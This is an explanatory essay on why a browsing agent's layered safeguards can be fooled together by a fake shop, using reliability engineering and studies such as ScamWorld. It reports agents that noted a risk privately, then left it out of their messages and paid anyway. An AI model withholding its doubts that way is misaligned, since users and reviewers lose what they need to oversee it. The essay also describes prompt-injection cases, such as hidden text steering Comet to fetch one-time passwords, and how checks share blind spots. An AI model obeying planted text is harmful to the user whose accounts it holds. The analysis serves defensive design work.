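# Why the defenses of a browsing agent can fail together on a deceptive page

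## Browsing agents, deceptive pages and the checks meant to stop them

A browsing agent is a program that lets a large language model operate a web browser. The user types a request, and the agent opens pages, clicks, fills in forms and sends a message when it has finished. It often works inside the user's logged-in sessions, with access to a saved address and card, so a wrong click can cost the user money. Developers therefore add checks that can stop an action before it happens. How much more protection several checks give than one depends largely on where each gets its information.

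Agents that can buy things are now ordinary consumer products. OpenAI's Dots are assistants inside ChatGPT that browse, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. They came only with a $100 plan until December 2, 2026, when OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, names Meta's Muse and an agent from the startup Instinct as rivals to Dots. Other agents run in the browser itself, including Perplexity's Comet, Gemini in Chrome and Claude in Chrome, all listed by Iqbal (2026) in *What It Is, Not What It Says*.

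### How an agent reads a page and acts on it

The agent works in a loop, which *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) breaks into sensing, planning and acting. The model receives the current page and picks a next step. The harness, which is the ordinary code around the model, carries out that step in the browser. The model then receives the changed page, and the loop repeats until the task is done.

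A page can reach the model as HTML, an accessibility tree or a screenshot. HTML, the markup from which the browser builds the page, is the most direct form, but it is bulky. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), a form field labeled "Total Weight (kg)" takes more than 100 lines of markup. The accessibility tree, a simplified description that browsers maintain for screen readers, covers the same field in two entries, a heading with reference number 38 and a text box with number 39. To fill in the box, the model outputs a command to type text into element 39, and the harness does the typing. On a screenshot, the model picks the spot to click. A screenshot preserves layout and overlapping windows, but models often miss small targets such as the day cells of a calendar.

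Many agents combine these. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested one such agent on reconstructed scam sites. The agent received a screenshot of the visible part of the page, the page's web address and a flat list of entries from the accessibility tree. It could click, type, select, scroll, open an address, or end the task by sending the user a message.

A page loses information when it is converted to text for the model. A browser tracks where documents come from and what each element can do, but in a text dump, as Iqbal points out, an advertisement and the shop's own checkout button are both just text. Browsers also show the site's address and ask permission for sensitive operations, but these features are designed for a person who is looking at each page, and when an agent is browsing there may be nobody looking.

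Reading a page in more than one form helps an agent against some tricks. Vardanyan reports that the security team at Brave, a browser maker, hid instructions for Comet in white text on a white background, which is invisible in a screenshot but readable in the markup. Using several forms doesn't help against a false customer review, which reads the same in the HTML, the accessibility tree and the screenshot.

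### Planted instructions and false claims

Brave's hidden text is a case of prompt injection, which is an instruction planted in content that a model reads and meant to be obeyed as if the user had given it. The user had asked Comet only to summarize a page, but the planted text led it to fetch one-time passwords from the user's email. An attacker who doesn't own the site can plant such text in a comment, a product review or an advertisement. Iqbal cites a figure that outside parties appear on 92% of web pages.

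The other threat is a deceptive page, which is a web page that makes false claims or uses misleading design to obtain money, data or consent, whether a person or an agent is reading it. For example, a user asks an agent to buy a camera, and the agent buys one from a shop that lists it in stock at a good price. The shop is fake and no camera arrives. Nothing on the page had to address the agent or change its goal, and the same text would have fooled a human shopper. As Wu and colleagues write, "an agent need not deviate from the user's task to cause harm."

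The distinction matters because many defenses against injection look for departures from what the user wanted or for content from an outsider. Iqbal's own system, INTACT, shows the model one page element at a time and asks the user before acting on anything a third party put there. It assumes that the site's operator is honest and leaves out attackers who control the site. That limit is sensible for a defense against injection, but it excludes fake shops, whose operators control the whole site.

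In practice the two threats overlap. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people with plausible stories. One example, which worked in half of the tests, was an email about restructuring paperwork that listed routine to-do items and asserted that the reader's assistant had full authorization to retrieve employee profiles. OpenAI concludes that filtering out such messages becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A successful injection still usually ends in an action the user never asked for, and a check can detect that mismatch. There is no such mismatch when the user asks for a purchase and the agent buys from a fake shop.

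### Three layers and what each one reads

Defense in depth means protecting a system with several layers, so that a threat must get past all of them. A layer is one check that can stop an action. Mudryi and colleagues proposed such a scheme for browsing agents in 2025, and the makers of commercial agents have built their own. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's in some detail.

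A shopping agent usually has three kinds of defense: a model's judgment, a reputation check on the site, and a person's approval. Chrome uses all three, with more than one check of some kinds. The planning model reads the page and decides what to do. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, then approves or vetoes each proposed action according to whether it serves the user's goal. Google gives the critic only metadata about the action, not the page's text, so that a malicious page cannot manipulate it directly. Another model checks every page the agent visits for prompt injection. Google's Safe Browsing service, which flags dangerous sites, and a model on the user's device scan for more traditional scams. Before a purchase, the agent is supposed to pause and either get the user's permission or have the user complete the step. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes the critic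 and the human approval in much the same terms eight months later.

A layer's view is everything it reads before it decides. At a fake shop, the views look roughly like this:

| Check | Its view | Who wrote what it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Planning model | The user's request and the page, often with its address | Apart from the request, the shop's operator |
| Critic | The user's goal and metadata about the proposed action | The user and the planning model |
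| Reputation list | The site's address and a list of known bad sites | Whoever examined or reported the shop earlier, if anyone did |
| Scam scanner on the device | The open page | The shop's operator |
| Human approval | The agent's request and log of steps, plus the page if the person looks | The agent, working from the operator's text |

Having a different view is not the same as having a different source. A source is an independent record that an attacker must corrupt separately, such as a company's own supplier list or, for a camera, the manufacturer's list of authorized dealers. The critic's view differs completely from the planning model's, and yet neither contains a record of who runs the shop. (OpenAI uses the word in another sense, for any route by which an attacker can influence a system.)

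### The fake camera shop

Fake shops have become easy to make. Just before Black Friday, CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) described scammers using AI to make convincing copies of real stores. In an early test described in *Scamlexity*, the security vendor Guardio made a plausible fake Walmart store with a single prompt to the website builder Lovable. Asked to buy an Apple Watch there, the AI browser Comet in some runs filled in the saved address and card details and paid without asking. In other runs it did not fall for the site, and when reporters tried Comet for iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say*, it filled a cart but would not check out. The test therefore showed that the failure could happen but gave little evidence of how often. Newer models still make the mistake on 11 to 35% of the scam sites that Wu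 and colleagues built.

Wu and colleagues also document a live case from 2026. The top sponsored result in a Google search for a TV on wheels led to a landing page, which redirected after about a second to a different domain. That domain, a throwaway .shop address, hosted a store using the name of the supermarket chain ALDI, with fake scarcity counters and four trust seals that nobody had issued. The real ALDI does not sell such a TV. Google's AI-written summary included this fact, so evidence against the shop was easy to find outside the shop's own site.

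Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a particular camera for under $900, and the agent follows an advertisement to a similar shop. The page shows the camera at $849, a rating of 4.8 stars, free returns and a row of security badges.

The planning model reads all this and finds what the user asked for. The operator created all the evidence the model sees except the address, and this is the first point at which a layer relies on the page. The model could look elsewhere, for example by searching for complaints about the shop. When Wu and colleagues explicitly allowed two models to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 attempts.

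The reputation check looks up the shop's address, finds no entry because the operator registered the domain last week, and lets the agent continue. It is the most independent of the checks because the lookup at the moment of purchase doesn't depend on the page's text. But an entry exists only if somebody has already examined or reported the site, and Wu and colleagues cite a measurement in which Safe Browsing flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites, with an average delay of 4.5 days. The scanner on the device does examine the shop at the time of purchase, but it reads the same page as the planning model, which is the second point of reliance.

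The critic then receives the proposed order and approves it, because the user wants a camera and the order is for a camera. If a planted instruction had told the agent to send the card number to some other site, the critic could have noticed the mismatch and vetoed the action. The critic relies on the page indirectly, since it evaluates an action that the planning model chose because it treated the page as true.

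The last check is the user's approval. The agent pauses and asks, for example, whether to order a camera for $849 from a well-reviewed shop with free returns. The price, reviews and returns policy all come from the deceptive page's operator, but the agent has restated them in its own words, which may make them more persuasive. The user can open the agent's log of steps or look at the tab, but the agent also wrote the log, and the tab shows the same deceptive page.

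This last step has two weaknesses. Chrome relies partly on other models to decide when to ask for confirmation, so a page that disguises a purchase as something harmless might prevent Chrome from asking. The agent can also fail to tell the user about its doubts. Wu and colleagues looked at 220 cases in which an agent noted a specific concern about the site, then took the harmful step anyway and wrote a message with that step. In 164 of them, the concern appeared in the model's private reasoning but in none of its messages. The experiment had no human approver, but a person who read only those messages would not have learned of the concern.

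### What the layers have in common

The purchase went through because the layers shared at least three distinct things. One is the page itself. The planning model, the scanner on the device and a person who opens the tab all read it, so a single well-made lie can deceive each of them directly.

Another is the agent's account of the page, which reaches the critic as a proposed action and the user as a log and a request. The account can repeat false claims from the page and, as the missing concerns show, omit true ones. Hiding the page from a reviewer, as Google does with its critic, protects the reviewer from planted text but leaves it dependent on what the agent reports.

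The third is the underlying model. Google built the critic with Gemini, the same model family as the planner, and two copies of one model may miss the same things even when they read different inputs. Using a different model does change some verdicts. On 105 of Wu and colleagues' tasks, different models named the same main concern about a site but made opposite decisions. Still, a second model that reads only the page cannot learn that the shop has no stock.

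Another layer of defense adds less protection if it tends to be fooled by the same pages as the others. The usual case for stacking layers assumes that they fail independently, so that their miss rates (the share of bad actions each lets through) multiply and a few mediocre checks make a strong barrier. In the example, though, the earlier layers have mostly removed the clumsy fake shops and those already on a list. The person approving the purchase sees the ones that remain, which are new, convincing and described by an agent that took them for real. That person's miss rate on these shops is what matters, and it could be far higher than their miss rate on fake shops in general. The approval step gives the full protection that multiplication predicts if the approver is no likelier to be fooled when the other layers have been, but it adds little more than a click if the approver is then nearly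 certain to be fooled.

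## How safety engineers model failures with a shared cause

One argument for stacking layers is that their miss rates multiply. Suppose three layers each have a miss rate of 10%. Out of 1,000 deceptive purchases, the first layer lets 100 through, the second lets 10 of those through, and the third lets one through. The joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

That result uses each layer's average miss rate, although the later layers check only the purchases that the earlier ones missed. The exact rule multiplies the first layer's miss rate by the second layer's miss rate on what the first one missed, and then by the third layer's miss rate on what both missed. Independence is the assumption that these conditional rates equal the overall ones. If all three layers instead miss the same purchases, the joint miss rate stays at 10%. Three layers that each miss 10% of bad purchases in separate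 tests could therefore let through one in a thousand or one in ten, and further separate tests would not show which.

### Why nuclear engineers stopped multiplying

Nuclear plants have backups for their pumps, valves and power supplies, so multiplying the failure rates gives a very small probability that a system and its backups all fail. That calculation leaves out events that can disable them all at once, such as the fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the foam that sealed a gap around some cables. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables. Cables for the backup systems ran through the same spaces as cables for the systems they backed up, and one reactor lost its emergency core cooling systems together. Operators kept the core covered with water using pumps meant for other jobs.

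Later that year, the US government's Reactor Safety Study tried to quantify such events. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes the study as the first guideline on modeling them. The study's analysts took the product of the individual failure rates as the lowest plausible joint rate and the smallest individual rate as the highest. They then used the geometric mean of the two as their estimate. For three layers with miss rates of 10% each, the bounds are 0.1% and 10%, and the geometric mean is 1%, ten times the product. The geometric mean was a convention rather than a measured value.

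Engineers call the failure of several components from one shared cause a common-cause failure. If the components also fail in the same way, it is a common-mode failure. A flood that shorts out a pump and makes a nearby gauge read too high causes a common-cause failure, while a bad batch of grease that jams three identical valves shut causes one that is also common-mode. The difference matters when someone checks for faults by comparing components. Two gauges that break in different ways will show different readings, which reveals a fault, but the comparison will miss the fault if both gauges break in the same way, because their readings will match.

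### The beta-factor model

In the same period, Karl Fleming, an engineer at the reactor company General Atomic, proposed the simplest model of common-cause failure. It splits each component's failures into those that affect only that component and those that also disable its redundant counterparts. The beta factor is the fraction of failures in the second group.

Let Q be the probability that one layer misses a bad action, and assume that all the layers have the same Q. The shared part of that probability is βQ and the separate part is (1 − β)Q. All n layers miss together if the shared cause occurs, with probability βQ, or if each one happens to miss for its own reasons, with probability ((1 − β)Q) multiplied by itself n times. Adding the two gives

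joint miss rate ≈ ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ + βQ

The sum slightly overcounts, because both things can happen at once, but the error is tiny when the numbers are small.

With a miss rate of 0.1 and a beta of 0.2, the separate part is 0.08 and the shared part is 0.02. All three layers miss with probability (0.08)³ + 0.02, or about 2.05%. This is about twenty times the 0.1% expected if all misses were independent, even though 80% of each layer's misses are independent of the other layers. The table shows the joint miss rate for other values of beta, with each layer's miss rate held at 10%.

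| Beta | Two layers | Three layers | Five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.00% | 0.10% | 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 1.08% | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| 0.05 | 1.40% | 0.59% | 0.50% |
| 0.1 | 1.81% | 1.07% | 1.00% |
| 0.2 | 2.64% | 2.05% | 2.00% |

The shared term βQ doesn't depend on n, so adding layers can't bring the joint miss rate below it. With a beta of 0.2, going from three layers to five lowers the joint miss rate by about 0.05 percentage points. Halving beta while keeping three layers nearly halves the rate. Under this model, a designer with limited money should usually spend it on removing the shared cause, even when beta is known only roughly.

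The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every component, so it can't represent an event that disables only two out of three. Rausand and Lundteigen cover several refinements, including a multiple beta-factor model that allows a shared cause to disable only some components. A more basic limitation is that beta measures how often components fail together but doesn't explain why.

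### Where the values of beta come from

The direct way to estimate beta is to count failures. Suppose the records of many similar pairs of components show 36 events in which one component failed alone and 2 in which both failed. That makes 40 component failures, of which 4 were shared, so beta is 4/40, or 0.1. Shared failures are rare at any one plant, so the nuclear industry pools its records. According to guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), staff at Idaho National Laboratory search plants' failure reports for common-cause events and code them into a database, which analysts use to estimate model parameters. Generic betas in nuclear guidance from the late 1980s ranged from about 0.03 for some pumps to about 0.2 for some valves and circuit breakers, with an average near 0.1.

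Analysts still have to decide which components belong in the same group. They usually group components with the same mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. A group can be too broad or too narrow, and a later NRC report warns that uncertainty about the grouping can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure.

Chemical plants and other process industries often lack such records. Many use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, which replaces counting with a questionnaire. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, describes the method. An engineer answers 37 questions covering 8 kinds of defense, each answer earns points, and the total determines beta. The questions cover, for instance, whether the channels use different technologies and whether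 their cables run apart. Under part 6 of the standard, beta falls between 0.5% and 5% for the logic unit that makes the decision and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. The 2010 edition then halves the value where there are three components and any one is enough, since some shared events will leave one of the three working. *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, covers this questionnaire and an older scoring scheme, Humphreys' method.

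The beta of 0.2 in the worked example is high by industrial standards, and a skeptic could fairly object to it. But even 0.01, the lowest value the standard allows for sensors, doubles the joint miss rate of three layers. The industrial range also applies to equipment that designers worked to keep separate. No handbook gives a beta for a language model and a person who both rely on one web page, and researchers have only begun to measure how often AI checks err together. A scammer can also search for a page that fools every layer, whereas machinery breaks by accident.

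### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Heat or dirt could wear out several pumps or valves at once, whereas software fails because someone made a mistake in writing it. In the 1970s, it seemed reasonable to hope that people working separately would make different mistakes, and N-version programming is based on that hope. Several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer.

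Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, working without consulting one another, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

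Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst was right on 99%. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on fewer than 130 inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with a test statistic of about 100, where 2.33 would have been enough for 99% confidence.

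Based on the published failure counts, a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions still fails about 19 times less often than a single version. If the versions failed independently, the vote would fail more than 600 times less often. A safety case that assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the voting system's failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

Supporters of N-version programming objected strongly, partly because the programmers were students and the problem was small. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that some of their critics had misstated what they did and found. They said they had tested only the assumption that versions fail independently, and had not concluded that the method was useless. Later work supports their finding about independence. For example, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues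 (1991), in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, studied 20 versions of an aerospace program from four universities and found more coincident failures than independence would predict.

In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined the 27 programs to find the faults behind the joint failures. Some programmers had made the same logical error. Others had made different errors, in different parts of the program, that caused failures on the same inputs. Because of these different errors, the researchers doubted that minor changes to the way people worked, such as using a different programming language for each version, would do much to reduce joint failures.

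Cheap AI-written code has recently revived interest in the method, since its main drawback was always having to pay for every program several times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions of one specification. Tests would be needed to show whether versions written by one model, or by several models trained on similar text, are more independent than those written by 27 students, and there is no obvious reason to expect that they are.

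Researchers can investigate whether checks like those of a shopping agent fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence for flight software, because the tolerable failure rate is so low that the necessary testing would take far too long. Layers that each miss 10% of deceptive pages are much easier to study. On 1,000 such pages, all three layers would miss about one if they failed independently, and about 20 if a shared cause accounted for 20% of each layer's misses (a beta of 0.2).

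### Hard inputs and the variance of difficulty

Before Knight and Leveson published their results, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already offered an explanation of how people who never talk to one another can fail together. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* starts from the observation that some inputs are harder than others.

They give each input x a difficulty θ(x), which is the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. On any one input, two separately written versions really are independent, and both fail with probability θ(x)². To get the overall rate of joint failure, one averages θ² over all the inputs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

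joint failure rate = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the product of the two versions' failure probabilities. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is unrealistic. Otherwise, under this model, two versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if their developers copied nothing from each other.

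The effect can be very large. Suppose each version fails with probability 0.9 on the hardest 10% of inputs and with probability 0.01 on the rest. Each version then fails on 9.9% of inputs overall. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.98% of inputs, but they actually do so on 8.1% (0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.0001). When the first version fails, the input is very probably a hard one, so the second version also fails 82% of the time. Adding a third version lowers the joint failure rate only to 7.3%.

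The new and convincing fake shops that reach the person approving a purchase are hard inputs in this sense. The beta-factor model is close to the special case in which 2% of inputs are certain to defeat every version and the other 98% all have the same difficulty, about 0.08.

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the versions come from the same process and so find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, dropped that assumption. If one version comes from method A and the other from method B, each method has its own difficulty for each input, and the variance in the formula gives way to a covariance:

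joint failure rate = (mean difficulty for A) × (mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance can also be negative, when the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. The pair then fails together less often than independence predicts. In the example above, suppose each method still has trouble with 10% of inputs, but a different 10%. Each version is as unreliable as before, but the two now fail together on about 0.19% of inputs, roughly a fifth of what independence predicts and a fortieth of the rate when the hard inputs coincide.

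This is the strongest theoretical argument for layers that work in different ways, and it shows that the layers need to do poorly on different inputs. Two methods can look very unlike each other and still do poorly on the same inputs, in which case the covariance stays positive and much of the benefit disappears. The formula doesn't predict the covariance, so someone has to measure it by running both methods on the same inputs.

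### Coupling factors, separation and diversity

Engineers trace a common-cause failure in physical equipment to a root cause, which did the damage, and a coupling factor, the property that exposed several components to it. At Browns Ferry, a candle started a small fire, which disabled several systems because their cables shared a route. Removing a coupling factor is often easier than foreseeing every possible root cause.

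Location is the most visible coupling factor, and shared maintenance is another. At Three Mile Island in 1979, someone had left the valves on both emergency feedwater lines closed, apparently after a routine test, so neither line could deliver water to the steam generators when the main pumps stopped. Shared design is a third factor, because a flaw in the design is present in every unit and the same conditions can make them all fail.

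An input can trigger the shared failure. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, carried two identical navigation computers running the same software, one as a backup. The rocket's horizontal speed produced a number too large for a conversion in the code. The backup shut down, and the active unit shut down less than a tenth of a second later for the same reason. Both computers were in working order, but they had the same flaw and received the same data, so the backup did not help.

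The two standard remedies are separation and diversity. Separation puts distance or a barrier between components so that one event cannot reach them all. After Browns Ferry, US fire rules gave plants a few ways to protect redundant cables, such as a barrier rated to withstand fire for three hours, or 20 feet of clear space plus fire detectors and automatic sprinklers. Separation can also apply to time and staff, for example when different crews service two pumps in different weeks. But it doesn't protect against a shared design flaw, so the two Ariane computers would have shut down together even if they had been at opposite ends of the rocket.

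Diversity means using components that work differently. A tank might have one level gauge that relies on pressure and another that uses a float, so that a clogged pressure line doesn't affect the float. Diversity costs more, because the plant needs different spare parts and staff with different training. It also protects against a shared cause only if the components differ in a way that matters for that cause, so two pressure gauges of different makes would both be wrong if they shared a clogged line.

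### The frozen sensors of flight 888T

A plane crash in 2008 involved almost every part of this problem, including the people meant to be the last safeguard. XL Airways Germany was about to return a leased Airbus A320 to Air New Zealand, and on November 27 its pilots took off from Perpignan, France, to check the plane's systems. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), records that the crew lost control while checking a function meant to prevent a stall. The plane crashed into the sea, killing all seven people aboard.

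A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. The A320 measures this angle of attack with three sensors, each with a small vane on the outside of the fuselage, and its computers normally stop the pilots from exceeding a safe value. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the plane without covering the sensors. Water got into sensors 1 and 2, froze at cruising altitude and locked their vanes at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, according to the BEA findings quoted in *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016). The root cause was water, and the coupling factors were the sensors' common design and the rinse that wet them both.

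The monitoring system gave no warning because the two sensors had stuck at nearly the same time and angle. This was a common-mode failure in the strict sense. If one sensor had stuck at 4 degrees and the other at 12, the difference would have been much easier to detect.

The pilots then slowed the plane at about 3,000 feet, far below the altitude that Airbus specifies for this check, and waited for the protection to take over. It never did, because the readings from the two frozen vanes still matched the angle of a plane in cruise. The pilots' display also showed minimum speeds that were too low, because the computers had calculated them from the same vanes. The human layer of defense therefore depended partly on the same sensors as the automatic one. Sensor 3 still worked and set off the stall warning at 99 knots, according to an account by the Flight Safety Foundation. By then the automatic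 trim had moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, fully nose-up. The captain pushed the nose down but did not correct the trim by hand, and the crew never regained control.

The one other clue was a mismatch between two estimates of the plane's weight, one calculated from the angle of attack and the other from the takeoff weight and the fuel burned. The estimates drifted apart once the vanes froze, and a message to check the gross weight appeared on a screen, but nobody noticed it. The fuel record was independent of the sensors and contradicted them, but it only triggered that message.

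According to the findings that Albright quotes, the blocked pair of sensors made the protection inoperative while the third sensor was working. This is a little narrower than the way people often describe the accident, as two wrong sensors outvoting a right one. The *Interim Report* (2015) from the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, documents the voting itself for a later flight of a closely related plane, an Airbus A321 whose first two sensors froze while it was climbing out of Bilbao in November 2014. The plane's flight-control computers compare each of the three values with the average of all three and reject any that is too far from it. As long as the first two pass this test, the computers use only those two.

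Readings of 4, 4 and 10 degrees average 6, so the 10 is farthest from the average even if it is correct. On the A321, the computer rejected the third sensor about a minute after the crew switched off the autopilot. If the computers on flight 888T followed the same rule, they would have relied on the frozen pair whether or not they formally rejected the third sensor. Taking the middle value would have given the same result.

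A shopping agent's layers usually work by veto, so one correct check can stop a purchase even if all the others approve it. Aircraft designers avoid a veto here because a single faulty sensor could then push the nose down for no reason. A browsing agent has a milder form of this problem when its checks block good actions, which are called false rejections. A US rule for this family of planes, listed by the US Department of Transportation, keeps the three sensors but requires flight-control software that is better at detecting blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

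On the 2014 flight, the frozen sensors caused the opposite error. The computers calculated that the plane was close to a stall and pushed its nose down until it was descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The commander stopped the descent by holding the stick back, and had to keep pulling to stay level. The plane had automatically sent the readings of all three sensors to the airline's technicians on the ground. They looked at the individual values, suspected that the first two sensors had frozen, and suggested switching off the units connected to them. The crew switched off one, which disabled the protection, and the plane landed with all 109 people unhurt.

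## Model judgment: how one page misleads the agent and its reviewers

A model that judges an online shop usually has only the shop's own page to go on, whereas the technicians who helped the A321 crew could compare three sensor readings. A second model that reviews the decision often reads the same page, or the first model's account of it.

### The cues a model uses and who controls them

The operator of a shop's page chooses the prices, reviews, seals, contact details and terms that a model reads there. The web address is a partial exception, because a scammer can't register a domain that somebody else owns, but plausible unused names are cheap. In ScamWorld, a collection of rebuilt scam sites from Wu and colleagues, a believable domain under the site's own brand more than doubled the odds that an agent would take the harmful step.

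The address also had little influence on the models' judgments. When agents flagged a site as suspicious, nearly all the evidence they cited came from the page's content, and only 3.2% of their replies cited the address alone. Hiding the address raised the rate of harmful actions by about 2 percentage points. The agents that went wrong rarely looked further. After the main warning sign appeared, only 13 of 492 opened the site's About, terms, reviews or contact page.

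Harmful actions went up by 5 points when the researchers removed fake trust signals, such as invented reviews, seals and team pages. The difference was not statistically conclusive, but if it is real, a scammer would do better to leave these signals out.

A different group from ScamWorld's tested which kinds of wording persuade an agent. In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) built 500 test tasks for an attack they call AgentBait, in which a lure, such as a prize or an official notice, led toward a harmful step, such as entering a bank card number. Agents built on five open-source frameworks, all running the 2024 model GPT-4o, took the harmful step in 67.5% of tests. Lures worked most often when they were presented as the next step of the task (76.0%) or as a message from a trusted party (75.8%). Deleting words like "official," "government" and "bank" from the trusted-party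 pages cut the success rate by 14.3%. In a separate test on a course registration form, adding a line that described the extra steps as part of the registration raised the success rate from 55% to 78%.

Urgency, which works well on people, was the weakest of the five lures at 62.6%. *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* (Roy, Halder and colleagues, 2026) compared matched pairs of fake sites with and without urgency cues and found no significant difference. The paper suggests that a countdown timer doesn't make an agent feel rushed.

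### Why an injection filter finds nothing

An injection filter looks for instructions aimed at the model. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of 14,719 web pages for training and testing such filters. In the simpler attacks, a hidden block contains an instruction to do another task first, or a link's address contains orders for the model. Harder attacks rewrite visible text to include an instruction that fits the page's subject. The researchers also added harmless text that resembles an attack, to stop a filter from scoring well by matching suspicious phrases.

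The fake camera shop's page contains no such instruction. It lists a camera at $849, in stock, with free returns, as an honest dealer's page could. If an honest shop and a fake one had identical pages, any check that read only the page would have to treat them alike. It would either allow both purchases and miss the fraud, or block both and reject a good purchase. Neither a better model nor a second model could tell the shops apart from the same text. OpenAI's comparison of filtering with lie detection, mentioned earlier, fully applies here because the evidence that would expose the lie is outside the page.

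A careful reader can often find something wrong with a fake shop, because most are not perfect copies of honest ones. ScamWorld measures how often agents find such flaws and whether they then stop.

### What ScamWorld measured

For ScamWorld, published in November 2026, Wu and colleagues collected 88,009 web addresses that had been reported as scams. They recovered what pages they could from the live web and archives, then rebuilt 363 sites as working local copies, covering 16 kinds of scam and 26 languages. They built 53 legitimate sites the same way to check that agents weren't refusing everything.

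Many real frauds become visible only after payment, when the goods fail to arrive. The researchers thought it unfair to expect an agent to detect something the page doesn't show, so they made each site display a "key red flag" before the final step. On a rental site, for example, the terms stated that a $150 deposit to a private owner would not count toward the rent. For about half the sites, the recovered pages already contained at least part of the red flag, and the researchers added it to the rest. ScamWorld's scams are therefore easier to detect than a shop that shows no red flag but never ships the goods.

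Six models from six companies made 2,262 attempts on the scam sites. They took the harmful final step in 492 attempts, or 22%. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest rate, at 11%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash the highest, at 35%. All six completed at least 94% of the tasks on legitimate sites.

Agents went ahead in 28% of scams involving payments but only 2% of those asking for credentials, card details or wallet access. When the user's instruction contained a password, code or recovery phrase, no agent submitted it. One plausible explanation is that training teaches models to guard secrets, whereas paying is a normal part of shopping. In non-delivery fraud, the category that includes the fake camera shop, agents paid in 31% of attempts, with individual models ranging from 16% to 49%.

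Roy and colleagues had found that older models were much less careful with secrets. They gave GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Scout a user's personal data and sent them to 91 fake sites. Without privacy guidance, critical data such as a social security number or card number reached the attacker in 54% to 93% of sessions, depending on the model. The sites and tasks differed from ScamWorld's, so the use of newer models may explain only part of the difference in results.

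The failures in ScamWorld were concentrated on a minority of sites. Of the 363 sites, 186 deceived none of the six models and 13 deceived all six. If the models had erred independently at the same average rates, the expected number of sites deceiving all six would have been less than one. The hardest sites looked like ordinary shops or services and asked for an ordinary payment. These were the difficult inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and they were difficult for models from competing companies.

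### Agents that notice a risk and proceed

In 220 of the 492 harmful attempts (45%), the agent had named a specific risk before acting. One agent questioned the rental deposit and then paid it. Another noted that a site required 200 rubles to release a bonus of 100 rubles, but still paid. The agents often described such terms accurately but treated them as ordinary steps in a transaction.

When agents expressed concern but went ahead anyway, they cited the user's request as the reason in 317 of 354 cases. Some treated a spending limit as approval for any fee that fit within it. Agents that stopped noted in 1,230 of 1,700 cases that the same kind of request did not authorize the site's terms. Wu and colleagues caution that the models' stated reasons may not be the causes of their behavior. After raising a concern, agents still took the final step in 23% of payment tasks but in less than 1%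 of tasks involving credentials, card details or wallet access.

Roy and colleagues also found that agents may suspect a site and still submit data to it. Even with their strongest safety prompt, agents submitted critical data in 35.9% of sessions where they had flagged the site as suspicious, compared with 66.1% where they had voiced no suspicion. An agent's stated suspicion is therefore useful evidence, but a defense that acts only on it will miss many attacks. The researchers recommend intercepting the outgoing submission with a check that the agent's reasoning doesn't control.

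If the agent doesn't report its doubt, as in most of the 220 cases, the next layer can't use it. A proposed order looks the same whether or not the agent doubted the shop. The next layer then has to find the problem itself, either from a page that has already misled the agent or from the agent's account, which leaves the problem out.

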